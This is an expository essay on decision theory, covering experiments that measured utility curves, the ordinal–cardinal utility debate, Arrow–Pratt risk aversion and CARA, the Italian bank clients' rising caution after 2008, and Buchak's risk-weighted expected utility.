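Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes, two philosophers at Stanford, and the psychologist Sidney Siegel set out to do better. In the first half of 1954 they recruited nineteen male students who had turned up for dull jobs such as stapling at a dollar an hour. Each student heard that he could instead spend two hours gambling with his $2 wages, and that if he lost them all he would have to do the stapling for nothing for the rest of the time. Only one person declined. (The experimenters had privately promised the university's employment service that nobody would average less than $2 a session.)

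The experimenters avoided complicated odds by using only bets with two equally likely results, but even these were hard to find. Most students preferred to bet on one side of a coin, and most also had a preference between odd and even numbers on a die. The experimenters then made a die with the syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. With this die, the students did not care, to within a cent, which syllable went with the better prize, so the experimenters concluded that the students thought the two syllables equally likely.

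They then gave a loss of 4 cents a utility of −1 and a gain of 6 cents a utility of +1, and looked for four more sums spaced evenly along the utility scale. To find the first, they offered a choice between a certain loss of 4 cents and a toss that would either win 6 cents or lose some larger amount. If the student is indifferent, the two utilities in the toss must average −1, so the larger loss has a utility of −3. They used each sum they found in the bets that determined the next. In the table, c, d, f and g stand for the four sums, and a positive number of cents is a gain.

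| Sum to find | Toss offered | Alternative | Utility | Someone who goes by average winnings | Student 1 | Student 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 6 or c | −4 for certain | −3 | −14 | −11 to −10 | −14 to −13 |
| d | d or c | 6 or −4 | 3 | 16 | 11 to 12 | 14 to 17 |
| f | d or f | 6 or c | −5 | −24 | −18 to −15 | −25 to −21 |
| g | g or f | 6 or −4 | 5 | 26 | 14 to 18 | 23 to 28 |

The students hardly ever changed their minds about a bet, so Davidson and colleagues looked for the point where changing one sum by a single cent reversed the choice, rather than waiting for students to accept a bet half the time. The table therefore gives ranges, which widen because errors in the earlier sums carry over into later ones.

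Almost any set of answers would have produced four such sums, so the real test was a further set of bets. For example, a toss between winning 6 cents and losing f should be exactly as good as a toss between losing 4 cents and losing c, because the utilities have the same total (1 − 5 = −1 − 3). Another check compared a toss between −4 cents and g with a toss between 6 cents and d. Student 1's curve implies that he would rather toss for a gain of 18 cents or a loss of 4 than for a gain of 6 or 11, even though the first toss has a lower average, 7 cents against 8.5. His choices fitted this prediction.

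Fifteen of the nineteen students passed the checks. Of the four who failed, two had not really wanted to gamble with their pay, and the other two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. The result is better evidence for the theory than the Harvard predictions were, although the experimenters made the checks easier to pass in two ways. When the first check suggested that a student's liking for gambling had distorted the value of c, they shifted c by a cent and recalculated the later sums. They did this for a third of the students. They also left out the checks that compared a toss with a guaranteed sum, where a liking or dislike for gambling itself would distort the results most.

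For twelve of the fifteen students, utility did not rise in a straight line with money. Moscati, drawing on the three men's 1957 book, reports that ten had curves that were convex for gains and concave for losses, and two had the reverse. These ten were therefore willing to pay a little for a chance of a small win, and also to avoid the risk of a small loss. Friedman and Savage had drawn a similarly shaped curve in 1948 to explain why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance, but they were thinking of much larger sums.

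The curves were also fairly stable. Davidson and colleagues tested eight of the students again after a few days or weeks, and seven gave substantially the same results. Three repeated their earlier choices exactly, without any reminder. (The count in the later book is nine out of ten.) The researchers also measured how likely five students felt a one-in-four chance to be, and the figures centred on about 0.21. They regarded this result as tentative, but it supports the worry about Mosteller and Nogee's odds.

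Money simplified the experiments in one respect, because everyone could be expected to want more of it. Early in 1955, Davidson and Suppes tried the same approach on seven music students, with classical records as the prizes. So many of the students' preferences were circular that it was hard to find even ordinal utilities for the records. Moscati suggests that the records may have seemed too similar.

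In these experiments, people played for cents in a laboratory. The mathematicians Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa admired the Stanford experiment but doubted that such measurements would apply elsewhere, and Suppes later called the experimental work "entirely too fragile" for the claims made for utility theory. Herfeld describes a more serious difficulty, which is that experiments from the 1960s to the 1980s found that the measured utilities depended on the experimenter's method. If people ranked all lotteries by expected utility, every sound method would give the same curve apart from its zero and unit.

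### What the curves measure

Economists would have disagreed about what a utility curve measured even if the experiments had produced a perfect one. Baccelli and Mongin describe three views: that von Neumann and Morgenstern had revived the nineteenth-century idea of utility as measurable satisfaction, that they had found a new kind of cardinal utility, and that their utility was really ordinal. Friedman and Savage (1952), in *The Expected-Utility Hypothesis and the Measurability of Utility*, were mainly interested in whether the theory predicted choices, and thought that the Harvard results justified "mild optimism".

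William Baumol criticised the new utility from an ordinalist standpoint in 1951. In *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal* (1958), he set out to show that in the older economists' sense it was "just an ordinal measure" (quoted by Econlib). This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem, which allows only positive affine transformations, if we specify which numbers we are transforming.

Suppose we calculate the three-outcome agent's expected utilities from the original numbers and then square them. Middling gets 0.25 and the 40 per cent gamble gets 0.16, so the agent still refuses the gamble. The agent accepted it earlier only because we squared the utilities of the outcomes before averaging them. The agent's preferences over lotteries are only a ranking, and any increasing transformation of the expected utilities represents that ranking equally well. We have less freedom to transform the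 utilities of the outcomes because we average them afterwards. Baccelli and Mongin call such a utility function over outcomes "relatively" cardinal, meaning that it is cardinal only given a particular formula, and they think much of the dispute arose because people missed this.

Ordinalists therefore had less reason to worry about the new utility than its name suggested. It required only a ranking, though one that covered more options than the shopper's.

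Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit the economist Daniel Ellsberg with being the first to clarify, in a 1954 article, the peculiar sense of utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Ellsberg contrasted it with the older notion of measurable utility, in which a larger difference in utility meant a larger gain in satisfaction that someone might detect by reflecting on their own feelings. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a larger difference means that a person would make certain choices among gambles. Utilities measured from feelings therefore need not match those measured from choices among gambles.

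A graph of utility against money looks like a graph of satisfaction, but equal steps in utility need not be equally pleasing. On student 1's curve, the step from a gain of 6 cents to a gain of 11 or 12 is as large as the step from a loss of 10 or 11 cents to a loss of 4. This means only that he rated a toss between +6 and −4 about as good as a toss between the two more extreme sums. The curve does not show whether he was going by how much he enjoys each sum or by how he feels about a wide spread of results, just as the coffee drinkers' identical choice did not show their different reasons for making it.

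Readers can make a similar mistake when comparing different people's curves. Mosteller and Nogee gave a loss of 5 cents a utility of −1 for every subject, but this does not mean that the students and the guardsmen minded losing a nickel equally. Davidson and colleagues point out that the experimenter's choice of which two sums to assign fixed utilities affects even whether a curve lies above or below the straight line at a given sum. To compare their own curves with the Harvard ones, they first rescaled the Harvard utilities by a positive affine transformation. They then compared each curve's slope in one place with its slope in another, since the ratio of the two does not depend on the zero or unit.

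### Certain sums and bets

According to Herfeld's account of Moscati's book, the quarrel over ordinal and cardinal utility faded as economists came to treat the two as ways of assigning numbers rather than as views of what utility really is. Which one we need then depends on the choices we want to predict.

All fifteen of the Stanford curves are ordinally the same, because the experimenters assumed that each student preferred more money to less. To predict which of two guaranteed sums a student would take, we can use his own curve, another student's, or any other function that rises with money. If we required the curves to be cardinally the same for this purpose, we would treat students as different even though they would all make the same choices between guaranteed sums.

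With bets, the curves are no longer interchangeable. Suppose we offer students 1 and 8 a choice between a certain loss of 4 cents and a coin toss between winning 6 cents and losing 12. The certain loss has a utility of −1 for both. Student 8 would have to lose at least 13 cents to reach a utility of −3, so the toss has an expected utility above −1 for him, and he should take it. Student 1 reaches −3 at a loss of 10 or 11 cents, so the toss has an expected utility below −1 for him, and he should accept the certain loss even though the toss would cost him only 3 cents on average. To be sure of predicting each student's choices among all such bets, we need his own curve or one that is cardinally the same.

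## Bank clients before and after the 2008 financial crisis

Davidson and colleagues tested some Stanford students twice, and most gave much the same answers both times, but little had happened to the students in between. In the summer of 2007, a large Italian bank surveyed some of its clients about their attitudes to risk, and many of them answered the same questions again in June 2009. By then the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed, share prices had plunged, and the clients had become much more cautious.

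Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2017), in *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, tried to find out why the clients had become more cautious. The crisis might have changed the clients' utility functions. But people can also become more cautious with the same utility function, if they have lost money or now think the odds are worse.

### Two doors and a service exit

The 2007 survey covered 1,686 clients with at least €10,000 at the bank. Two years later, 666 of them agreed to a short telephone interview. Their attitudes to risk in 2007 had been similar to those of the clients who did not take part again.

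In one question, the clients chose among four combinations of risk and return for their investments. The proportion who wanted low returns and no risk rose from 16 to 43 per cent. This rise is hard to interpret, because a client who expects shares to fall may avoid them without disliking risk more than before.

In the other question, which did not involve shares, the interviewer asked the client to imagine a room with two doors, one with €10,000 behind it and the other with nothing. The client could choose one of these doors or leave by a service door with a known sum. The interviewer first offered €100, then raised the offer to €500, €1,500, €3,000 and so on, up to €9,000, until the client accepted.

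This gives an estimate of the client's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the client finds as good as the gamble. The estimate is slightly too high, because the true value lies between the last sum refused and the first accepted. The risk premium is the gamble's average value, €5,000, minus the certainty equivalent, and it measures how much the client would give up to avoid the risk. The median premium rose from €1,000 to €3,500, so the typical client settled for €4,000 in 2007 and only €1,500 in 2009. The mean premium rose from €973 (according to the paper's text) or €792 (according to its tables) to €2,215.

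The winnings were hypothetical, but clients' answers had some connection with what they did with their own money. After Lehman's collapse, clients whose answer to the investment question had become more cautious sold an average of 5.2 per cent of their risky assets each month, against 2.1 per cent for the others. Before the collapse, the two groups had sold at almost the same rate. When clients were grouped by their answers about the doors instead, the difference in sales was small enough to be due to chance.

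### A measure of caution that ignores the zero and the unit

For an agent that maximises expected utility, caution about money comes from the bend in the utility curve. The obvious measure of the bend is the second derivative u″(x), the rate at which the slope u′(x) changes. But if we double every utility, the second derivative doubles as well, although the agent's choices stay the same. In the 1960s, the economist Kenneth Arrow and the statistician John Pratt solved this problem by dividing by the slope. The Arrow–Pratt coefficient is

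r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

If v = au + b, then v′ = au′ and v″ = au″. The a cancels when we divide v″ by v′, so u and v have the same coefficient of risk aversion.

Only a positive affine transformation of the utility function leaves the coefficient r(x) the same everywhere. Since r(x) is minus the derivative of ln u′(x), integrating it determines ln u′(x) up to an added constant, and so u′(x) up to a positive multiplier. Integrating again gives u(x) up to that multiplier and another added constant. Two smooth, increasing utility functions for money are therefore cardinally the same exactly when their coefficients agree at every amount.

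The coefficient also tells us roughly how much an agent would pay to avoid a small risk. Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, considers an agent with wealth x who faces a small gamble with an average of zero. The gamble lowers expected utility by about −½u″(x) times its variance, and giving up a sum π for certain lowers utility by about πu′(x). Setting these equal gives

π ≈ ½ × variance × r(x).

Suppose u(x) = ln x, so r(x) = 1/x. At a wealth of 100, a coin toss to win or lose 10 has a variance of 100, so the agent should pay about ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 to avoid it. The exact figure is 0.501.

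Pratt showed that this local measure also settles how two agents compare on gambles of any size. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* proves that the following statements about two increasing utility functions u₁ and u₂ are equivalent:

- r₁(x) is at least as high as r₂(x) at every amount x.
- u₁ is a concave transformation of u₂, meaning that u₁ = g(u₂) for some increasing function g whose slope never rises.
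- The first agent's certainty equivalent is no higher than the second agent's for any gamble.

Since both functions rise with money, we can write u₁ = g(u₂) for some increasing g. Differentiating twice gives r₁ = r₂ − (g″/g′)u₂′. Both g′ and u₂′ are positive, so r₁ is at least as high as r₂ everywhere exactly when g″ is never positive, that is, when g is concave.

Let c₁ and c₂ be a gamble's certainty equivalents under u₁ and u₂. If g is concave, the average of g(u₂) over the gamble is at most g applied to the average of u₂. The average of g(u₂) is u₁(c₁), and g applied to the average of u₂ is g(u₂(c₂)), which is u₁(c₂). Hence c₁ is at most c₂. If g curved the other way over some range of money, a gamble within that range would give the opposite result.

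For example, ln x is a concave transformation of √x, because ln x = 2 ln √x. The coefficient is 1/x for ln x and 1/(2x) for √x. If two agents with these utilities each have €10,000 and face the two doors, the premium is €429 for the square-root agent and €858 for the logarithmic agent.

Many pairs of agents do not fit this pattern. If one is more cautious about small sums and the other about large ones, neither is more risk-averse in Pratt's sense. Each client answered questions about only one gamble, so a higher premium in 2009 does not show that the client had become more cautious about every gamble. If the client's utility function for the prize did change, its coefficient must have risen at some amount between €0 and €10,000.

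### The same utility function at a different wealth

An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its total wealth can take a bet with an even chance of losing 50 or gaining 70. If it has 100, the bet will leave it with either 50 or 170. The average of two logarithms is the logarithm of the square root of the product, so the bet is as good as having √(50 × 170), or about 92, for certain. This is less than 100, so the agent refuses. If it has 1,000, the bet is as good as having √(950 × 1,070), or about 1,008, so the agent accepts. It accepts whenever its wealth is more than 175.

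Growing richer has not changed this agent's preferences. With 1,000, it would still prefer a total of 100 to a coin toss between totals of 50 and 170, though we no longer offer it that choice.

But someone who recorded only gains and losses, leaving the rest of the agent's wealth out of the outcomes, would wrongly think that the preferences had changed. If we give losing 50 a utility of 0 and gaining 70 a utility of 1, no change has a utility of 0.57 when the agent has 100 and 0.43 when it has 1,000, so the two utility functions are cardinally different.

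Adding a constant to every amount of money or other quantity, rather than to every utility, usually changes an agent's choices. Cheu and Kreinovich (2007), in *Exponential Disutility Functions in Transportation Problems*, describe a driver who wants to minimize the average square of the travel time. One route takes 7 minutes, and another takes either 1 minute or 10 with equal probability. The driver takes the predictable route, because 49 is less than the other route's average of 50.5. Suppose the driver instead starts one minute further back, in a parking garage with only one way out, which adds a minute to every travel time. The average squares become 64 and 62.5, so the driver switches to the unpredictable route.

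We can work out which agents never behave like this. If wealth makes no difference to an agent's choices among gambles, then u(x) and u(x + w) express the same preferences about a prize x, whatever the wealth w. By the uniqueness theorem, one must be a positive affine transformation of the other:

u(x + w) = a(w)u(x) + b(w),

where a(w) is positive, and a and b may depend on w but not on x. Differentiating once with respect to x gives u′(x + w) = a(w)u′(x), and differentiating again gives u″(x + w) = a(w)u″(x). When we divide the second equation by the first, a(w) cancels and we get r(x + w) = r(x). The coefficient must therefore be some constant α.

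If α is 0, the slope never changes and utility is linear in money. Otherwise, Toda's integration gives u′(x) = C exp(−αx) with C positive, and then

u(x) = −(C/α) exp(−αx) + D.

For a cautious agent, α is positive, and we can choose C and D so that u(x) = −exp(−αx). Such an agent has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. If α is negative, the agent has a constant taste for risk. Linear and exponential functions are therefore the only possibilities, and both have the required property. For example, adding w to every amount in −exp(−αx) just multiplies every utility by exp(−αw).

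This derivation assumes that we can differentiate the function twice. Harvey (1987), in *Special Conditions on Risk Attitudes*, proves the result without that assumption and traces earlier versions to Arrow, Pratt and Johann Pfanzagl's 1959 work.

At any level of wealth, an agent with α = 0.01 refuses an even chance of losing 50 or gaining 70, while one with α = 0.005 accepts it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) as a target for training AI systems, so that getting richer would not make them more willing to take risks.

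CARA also lets us convert the clients' premiums into coefficients without knowing their wealth. A premium of €1,000 on the two doors corresponds to an α of about 0.00008 per euro, and a premium of €3,500 corresponds to about 0.00046, which is about 5.5 times as large. Guiso and colleagues give a factor of 3.5 for the median client because they treat the premium as proportional to the coefficient, which is accurate only for small gambles.

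Similarly, with logarithmic utility, multiplying every amount by the same positive number k only adds a constant to every utility, since ln(kx) = ln x + ln k. The agent that refuses to risk 50 for a gain of 70 when it has 100 therefore also refuses to risk 500 for a gain of 700 when it has 1,000.

To find every function with this property, we set u(kx) = a(k)u(x) + b(k) and differentiate twice, as before. This gives kr(kx) = r(x), so xr(x), the coefficient of relative risk aversion, must be a constant γ. Logarithmic utility has γ = 1, and the other solutions are the power functions x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), including the linear function (γ = 0).

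### Had the clients become poorer?

The clients' median net wealth, including homes, fell by roughly 7 per cent, from about €490,000 to about €456,000. With logarithmic utility, a client with the median wealth would have had a premium of about €25 in 2007 and €27 in 2009. For the premium to be €1,000 in 2007 and €3,500 in 2009, the client's total wealth would have had to fall from €8,000 to about €320.

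More risk-averse utility functions can match the 2007 premium, but they can't explain the change. A client with a net worth of €490,000 and a premium of €1,000 has a γ of about 40, whereas Toda thinks that most people's is between 2 and 5. Even if we accept a γ of about 40 and hold it constant, a 7 per cent loss of wealth raises the premium only to about €1,070. The high γ also suggests that many clients were thinking about the €10,000 on its own rather than as an addition to everything they owned.

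The best evidence against the wealth explanation comes from 295 clients who had no financial losses between September 2008 and February 2009, because they either owned no risky assets or had gained on their investments. Their mean premium rose from €649 to €2,260, a rise statistically indistinguishable from that among the other clients. They could have lost money elsewhere, but the result was similar for 184 clients who said all their financial wealth was at the bank. House prices had also risen in all but one of the local markets.

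People who had lost nothing might still have worried about their future income, which can make someone more cautious even if their utility function hasn't changed. But among clients without losses, the mean premium rose by about €1,580 for government employees, whose jobs were fairly safe, and €1,590 for everyone else. Retired clients had public pensions, and their premiums rose at least as much as those of people who were still working.

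### Had they become more pessimistic?

A change in beliefs can have the same effect as a loss of wealth. The logarithmic agent with 1,000 accepts an even chance of losing 50 or gaining 70, but it would refuse if it came to believe that its chance of winning was below 43 per cent, even though its utilities had not changed.

The clients did become more pessimistic about shares. The interviewers asked for the lowest and highest values that a €10,000 investment in a stock fund might have after a year, and for the chance that it would end up in the upper half of that range. The average expected return implied by the answers fell from 7.3 to 4.5 per cent. However, changes in clients' expectations were not significantly correlated with changes in their caution. More than a quarter of the 2007 respondents declined to answer in 2009. These clients had given particularly cautious answers about investments,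 but their answers about the doors were like everyone else's.

Beliefs about shares should not affect answers to the two-door question, where the odds are even, and this is a good reason to give that question more weight. But clients may not have treated the odds as even. A client who went by average winnings would also have moved from accepting €4,000 to accepting €1,500 if they had acted as though the chance of finding the prize had dropped from 40 to 15 per cent. We cannot tell from one gamble whether a client's utility changed or only the chance they acted on.

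A few more questions to each client could have separated the explanations better. If the only change is that a client has become poorer, adding the money she lost to every option should restore her old choices, because she is again choosing among the same final fortunes. To check her beliefs, an interviewer could use bets with only two possible results, since the shape of the utility function does not affect how she ranks them. For example, the interviewer could ask whether she would rather win €10,000 if the prize is behind the door she picks or if it is behind the other one. Someone who thinks she has only a 15 per cent chance of picking correctly will prefer the other door. If neither test explains her new caution, she is ranking gambles differently even though the fortunes and odds are the same, and expected utility theory can account for her choices only with a new utility function.

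Asking about the other door would not reveal one kind of pessimism. The crisis may have made bad results stand out, so that clients gave too much weight to whichever result was worse. Such a client would be equally cautious about both bets.

### A scene from a horror film

Guiso and colleagues suspected that the clients were frightened. They had no measure of the clients' fear, so in March 2011 they ran an experiment with 249 students at Northwestern University. About half, chosen at random, watched five minutes of the 2005 film *Hostel*, in which a young man is tortured in a basement. Then all the students answered the questions from the bank survey, with dollars in place of euros.

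The mean premium on the two doors was $3,198 for students who had watched the film and $2,526 for the rest. These figures exclude 27 students who stopped the film within the first minute and 13 who had already seen it. The effect came entirely from students who disliked horror films, whose mean premium was $3,256 with the film and $2,124 without it. For those who liked horror films, it was $2,437 with the film and $2,435 without it.

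A torture scene does not make students poorer or give them information about doors with prizes, so the experiment rules out two explanations that are hard to exclude for the bank's clients. It is weaker evidence about the clients because the difference of $672 is about half the rise in their mean premium, and because the students answered minutes after being frightened, while the clients answered nine months after Lehman's collapse.

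The experiment also doesn't establish that fear changes the utility function. Guiso and colleagues accept that fear may instead make bad results more salient. According to Advisor.ca, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania attribute the film's effect to the memories it brings back. If so, the students' utilities might not have changed. Even if fear does change the utility function, a frightened client might still have the same values.

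### How stable are the answers?

Financial professionals reacted much like the students. *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion* (Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which those who had to think about a stock market crash reported more fear and took fewer risks, although they had lost nothing. But when Weber and colleagues surveyed customers of an online broker in England between September 2008 and June 2009, people took less risk while their measured attitudes to risk stayed the same, which suggests that their beliefs or circumstances had changed. Guiso and colleagues reply that the English survey began when the crisis was already under way, so its first answers may have come from people who were already frightened.

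Individual answers also vary a great deal for no obvious reason. Most of the Italian clients became more cautious about the doors, but 27 per cent became less cautious. A client whose premium was €1,000 higher than another's in 2007 had, on average, a premium only about €140 higher in 2009, after allowing for age, sex and education. Random variation alone would not move the median from €1,000 to €3,500, so the change in the group is more credible than the change in any one client.

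Some of the variation may come from the day people answer. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports on 2,266 people who answered questions about risk every day during part of 2020. Their risk aversion moved from day to day with the change in the number of people in hospital with COVID-19, yet comparisons between whole waves of the survey suggested that it was stable. With only two interviews two years apart, like those with the bank's clients, researchers cannot tell a lasting change from a temporary one. Malmendier and Nagel's 2011 study of people who grew up during the Great Depression suggests that some changes do last, but the later eurozone crisis prevented Guiso and colleagues from finding out whether the change in the bank's clients did.

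## The gambler and the three books: is a change in caution a change in values?

A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he loves. He refuses to swap it for a coin toss that would leave him with either three copies or none. A decision analyst points out that the toss would give him one and a half copies on average, and concludes that he must be averse to risk. The gambler says this is nonsense. He says he has trained himself not to mind risk, but a second and third copy would be almost worthless to him, so he would have an even chance of losing a book he loves and almost nothing to gain.

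Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), in *What is Risk Aversion?*, tell this version of a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson. In Hansson's own version, a dialogue in *Risk aversion as a problem of conjoint measurement* (1988), the gambler does not own the book yet. He chooses one copy for certain over an even chance of two copies or none, and he still does when the analyst raises the two copies to three.

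Suppose a reader also refuses the swap. She would enjoy the second and third copies as much as the first, because she would give them to friends, but she hates the thought of ending up with none. She and the gambler would each give up their one copy only for at least a 90 per cent chance of three, with none otherwise. Expected utility theory then gives both of them a utility of 0 for no copies, 0.9 for one and 1 for three. This seems right for the gambler, to whom one copy is nearly as good as three, but by the reader's own account, one copy gives her only a third of the benefit of three.

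The same doubt arises when one person starts to refuse gambles that she used to accept. She may value the prizes differently, or she may only have become warier of risk.

### Becoming more cautious and nothing else

Only an agent's attitude to risk has changed if it ranks all sure outcomes as before but ranks some gambles differently, while its wealth and its beliefs about the odds stay the same. If it maximises expected utility before and after the change, its old and new utility functions rank sure outcomes in the same order but are not positive affine transformations of each other.

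This definition depends only on the agent's rankings, not its reasons. If the gambler made friends who wanted the book, he might start to accept the coin toss. He would still prefer three copies to one and one to none, so he would meet the definition even though his feelings about risk had not changed.

The ranking of sure outcomes has to stay the same because otherwise we cannot tell caution from taste. Suppose one diner prefers cake to fruit and fruit to nothing, while another prefers fruit to cake and cake to nothing. Each can choose either fruit for certain or a coin toss between cake and nothing. The second diner will take the fruit however much he enjoys gambling, because he prefers it to either result of the toss. So if the first diner takes the toss, her choice does not show that she is less cautious than he is.

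The economists Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman made this point in 1974 about agents who choose among bundles of several goods. According to Karni (1981), in *On the Correspondence Between Multivariate Risk Aversion and Risk Aversion with State-Dependent Preferences*, they observed that we can compare two agents' attitudes to risk only if both rank the bundles in the same way. Arrow and Pratt did not need to mention this condition because their theory was about money, and everyone in it prefers more money to less. One agent's utility function is an increasing transformation of the other's if and only if they rank the bundles in the same way. If that transformation is concave, the first agent will give up at least as much as the second to avoid any gamble, just as with money.

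Ruble (2011), in *Comparative risk aversion of different preferences*, replies that whether this restriction holds depends on what we mean by "more risk-averse". It holds if we mean that an agent is less willing to accept a wider spread of results around the same median. But if we mean that the agent would give up a larger risk premium in some fixed direction, such as an amount of one particular good, we can sometimes compare agents with different tastes. Even so, a diner who came to prefer fruit to cake and also began to refuse gambles would have changed more than her attitude to risk.

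The earlier choice between no coffee, one cup and two gives a cleaner case. In January, a woman's utilities for these are 0, 0.5 and 1. By June, her utilities are the square roots of those numbers, 0, 0.71 and 1, so she will now give up a sure cup only for at least a 71 per cent chance of two. Has she changed her values?

### No fact beyond the choices

The coffee drinker's preferences over sure amounts of coffee are the same as before, but her preferences over gambles have changed. If a utility function only summarises someone's preferences, there is no further question of whether she now cares less about the second cup or minds risk more, because either description fits the same choices. The economist John Harsanyi defended this kind of view in 1977, in comments on a paper by the philosopher John Watkins. Watkins had argued that someone might value each extra pound equally and still turn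 down favourable bets because they dislike gambling.

For someone who agrees with Harsanyi, the drinker's values have changed if "values" includes her ranking of gambles, but not if it covers only her ranking of sure outcomes.

Stefánsson and Bradley object that we want more from a theory of choice than a summary. We want to explain why the gambler refused the swap, and his reason was different from the reader's. We also use utilities to advise people, which seems to assume that the utilities exist before the choices we recommend. A theory of how people reason about what to do should also distinguish the considerations that they themselves distinguish.

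Part of this can be answered, because an adviser can work out utilities from someone's past choices and tell her which new choice would be consistent with them, without supposing that the numbers describe anything in her mind. The point about explanation is harder to dismiss. The gambler does not need a precise figure to know that a third copy is useless to him, even if some decision theorists are right to doubt that people can say how much they value a prize without thinking about gambles.

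His choices would also show it if we offered him something other than gambles. He would pay almost nothing for a second copy, while the reader would pay about as much as for the first. Buying a book involves no risk, so someone who goes only by choices can accept that these two people differ. Their utility functions didn't reflect the difference because we had looked only at their choices among gambles for copies of the book.

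### Strength of preference without gambles

Suppose we can find out how strongly the coffee drinker prefers one amount of coffee to another, without mentioning gambles. We could then record her answers in a second function, v, such that

v(w) − v(x) ≥ v(y) − v(z)

exactly when she prefers w to x at least as strongly as she prefers y to z. If the second cup adds exactly as much as the first, we can give none, one and two cups the values 0, 0.5 and 1. Her utility function for gambles, u, ranks the sure outcomes in the same order as v, so u = f(v) for some increasing function f.

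This allows two accounts of the change between January and June. In the first, v stayed at 0, 0.5 and 1, while f changed from f(v) = v to f(v) = √v, so she wants coffee just as she did before but has become warier of risk. In the second, f stayed the same and v changed to 0, 0.71 and 1. Perhaps coffee has started to keep her awake, so the second cup now adds only about two fifths as much as the first. Both accounts give the same u, and the truth may be a mixture.

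In 1982, James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin proposed measuring caution by f alone, applying the Arrow–Pratt coefficient to f instead of u. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, describe the result, −f″(v)/f′(v), as a measure of "pure" aversion to risk, which leaves out how much the person values the outcomes themselves. On this approach, an agent's values stay the same if its old and new v are cardinally the same, even if f has changed.

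Maurice Allais held that if someone has a utility function for gambles, it must be cardinally the same as v, so f must be a straight line. Bouyssou and Vansnick prove that this requires an extra condition. Whenever a person finds an outcome as good as a coin toss between two others, that outcome must also lie halfway between them in strength of preference. If every gamble has a certainty equivalent, this condition is also sufficient. The drinker met it in January. If her v has not changed, she no longer meets it in June, but she still satisfies all four conditions that give her a utility function.

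They also consider a weaker condition, which Allais believed would make u and v coincide. Suppose someone is indifferent between a gamble and a sure outcome, and we improve every result, including the sure one, by the same amount of v. If the person always remains indifferent, then f must be linear or exponential. Allais had overlooked the exponential functions. The argument is the same as the one for constant absolute risk aversion, with v in place of money.

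All this depends on whether v means anything. Allais asked people whether their preference for an inheritance of 400 million over one of 200 million was stronger than their preference for 300 million over 100 million. Mark Machina said he would respond by asking what the question meant.

Baccelli (2023) points out in *Ordinal Utility Differences* that the ranking of sure outcomes gives part of the answer. The step from no coffee to two cups contains the step from none to one, so it must be at least as large. But we cannot tell from a ranking which of two neighbouring steps is larger, and for the drinker we need to compare the first cup with the second.

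One way to do this is to offer exchanges. Baccelli and Mongin discuss a 1955 example by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, who imagined a housewife with a toaster and a floor waxer. She can trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she would rather make the first trade, she prefers the waffle iron to the toaster more strongly than she prefers the blender to the waxer. We could also promise the coffee drinker no coffee on Monday and one cup on Tuesday, then ask which day she would like an extra cup. If she is indifferent, the second cup is worth as much to her as the first. This assumes that Monday's coffee doesn't affect how much she wants on Tuesday.

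Baccelli and Mongin think that such exchanges, unlike gambles, connect strength of preference with choice. They admit that if both trades would leave the housewife worse off, she would refuse them both, so an experimenter would have to force her to make one. They also admit that it is unclear how to reward her for answering truthfully.

Several experiments have measured u and v for the same people. In 1983, Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville measured v through exchanges involving an item from outside the problem, and compared it with a u based on gambles. Other experimenters asked people to rate outcomes directly, or to name an outcome that felt halfway between two others. According to Bouyssou and Vansnick's review, most of these studies found large differences between a person's u and v. When asked about the difference, people explained it by features of risky situations. Roman Krzysztofowicz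 found that an exponential f often connected the two functions fairly well.

McCord and de Neufville found that u and v differed about as much as two versions of u that they had measured with different questions about gambles. A gap between u and v might therefore come from the questions and not from any attitude to risk, which weakens these results as evidence that f bends. Bouyssou and Vansnick suspect that the interviews partly construct people's preferences instead of uncovering them. This is a reason to distrust any particular estimate of f, but not to give up v and keep u, since u is unstable too.

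### A separate function for risk

Even if we could measure f perfectly, we would still be using expected utility to explain caution, and it has trouble with small bets. Imagine someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever her total wealth is below $300,000. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if she refuses because of the bend in her utility function, then with $290,000 she must also turn down an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion. Many people would refuse the small bet, but it is hard to imagine anyone refusing the large one.

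The philosopher Lara Buchak takes caution out of the utility function altogether. In Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014), an agent has probabilities, utilities and also a risk function r, which turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. The function never falls as the probability rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. To value a gamble, we list its outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. If Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, the gamble's risk-weighted expected utility is

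REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(Pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

The calculation starts from the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to do at least as well as, and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting that far. If r(p) = p, this is just expected utility. With only two outcomes, and a probability p of the better one, it becomes

REU = u(worse) + r(p)(u(better) − u(worse)).

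Suppose the coffee drinker's utilities for none, one and two cups are 0, 0.5 and 1 all year, but her risk function changes from r(p) = p in January to r(p) = p² in June. In June, a coin toss between none and two cups is worth 0 + 0.5² × (1 − 0) = 0.25, less than the 0.5 she gets from one certain cup. For her to be indifferent between the two, p² must be 0.5, which means about a 71 per cent chance of two cups. On Buchak's view, the drinker's values haven't changed, because her utility function hasn't. She has only become less willing to let a chance of doing better make up for a chance of doing worse.

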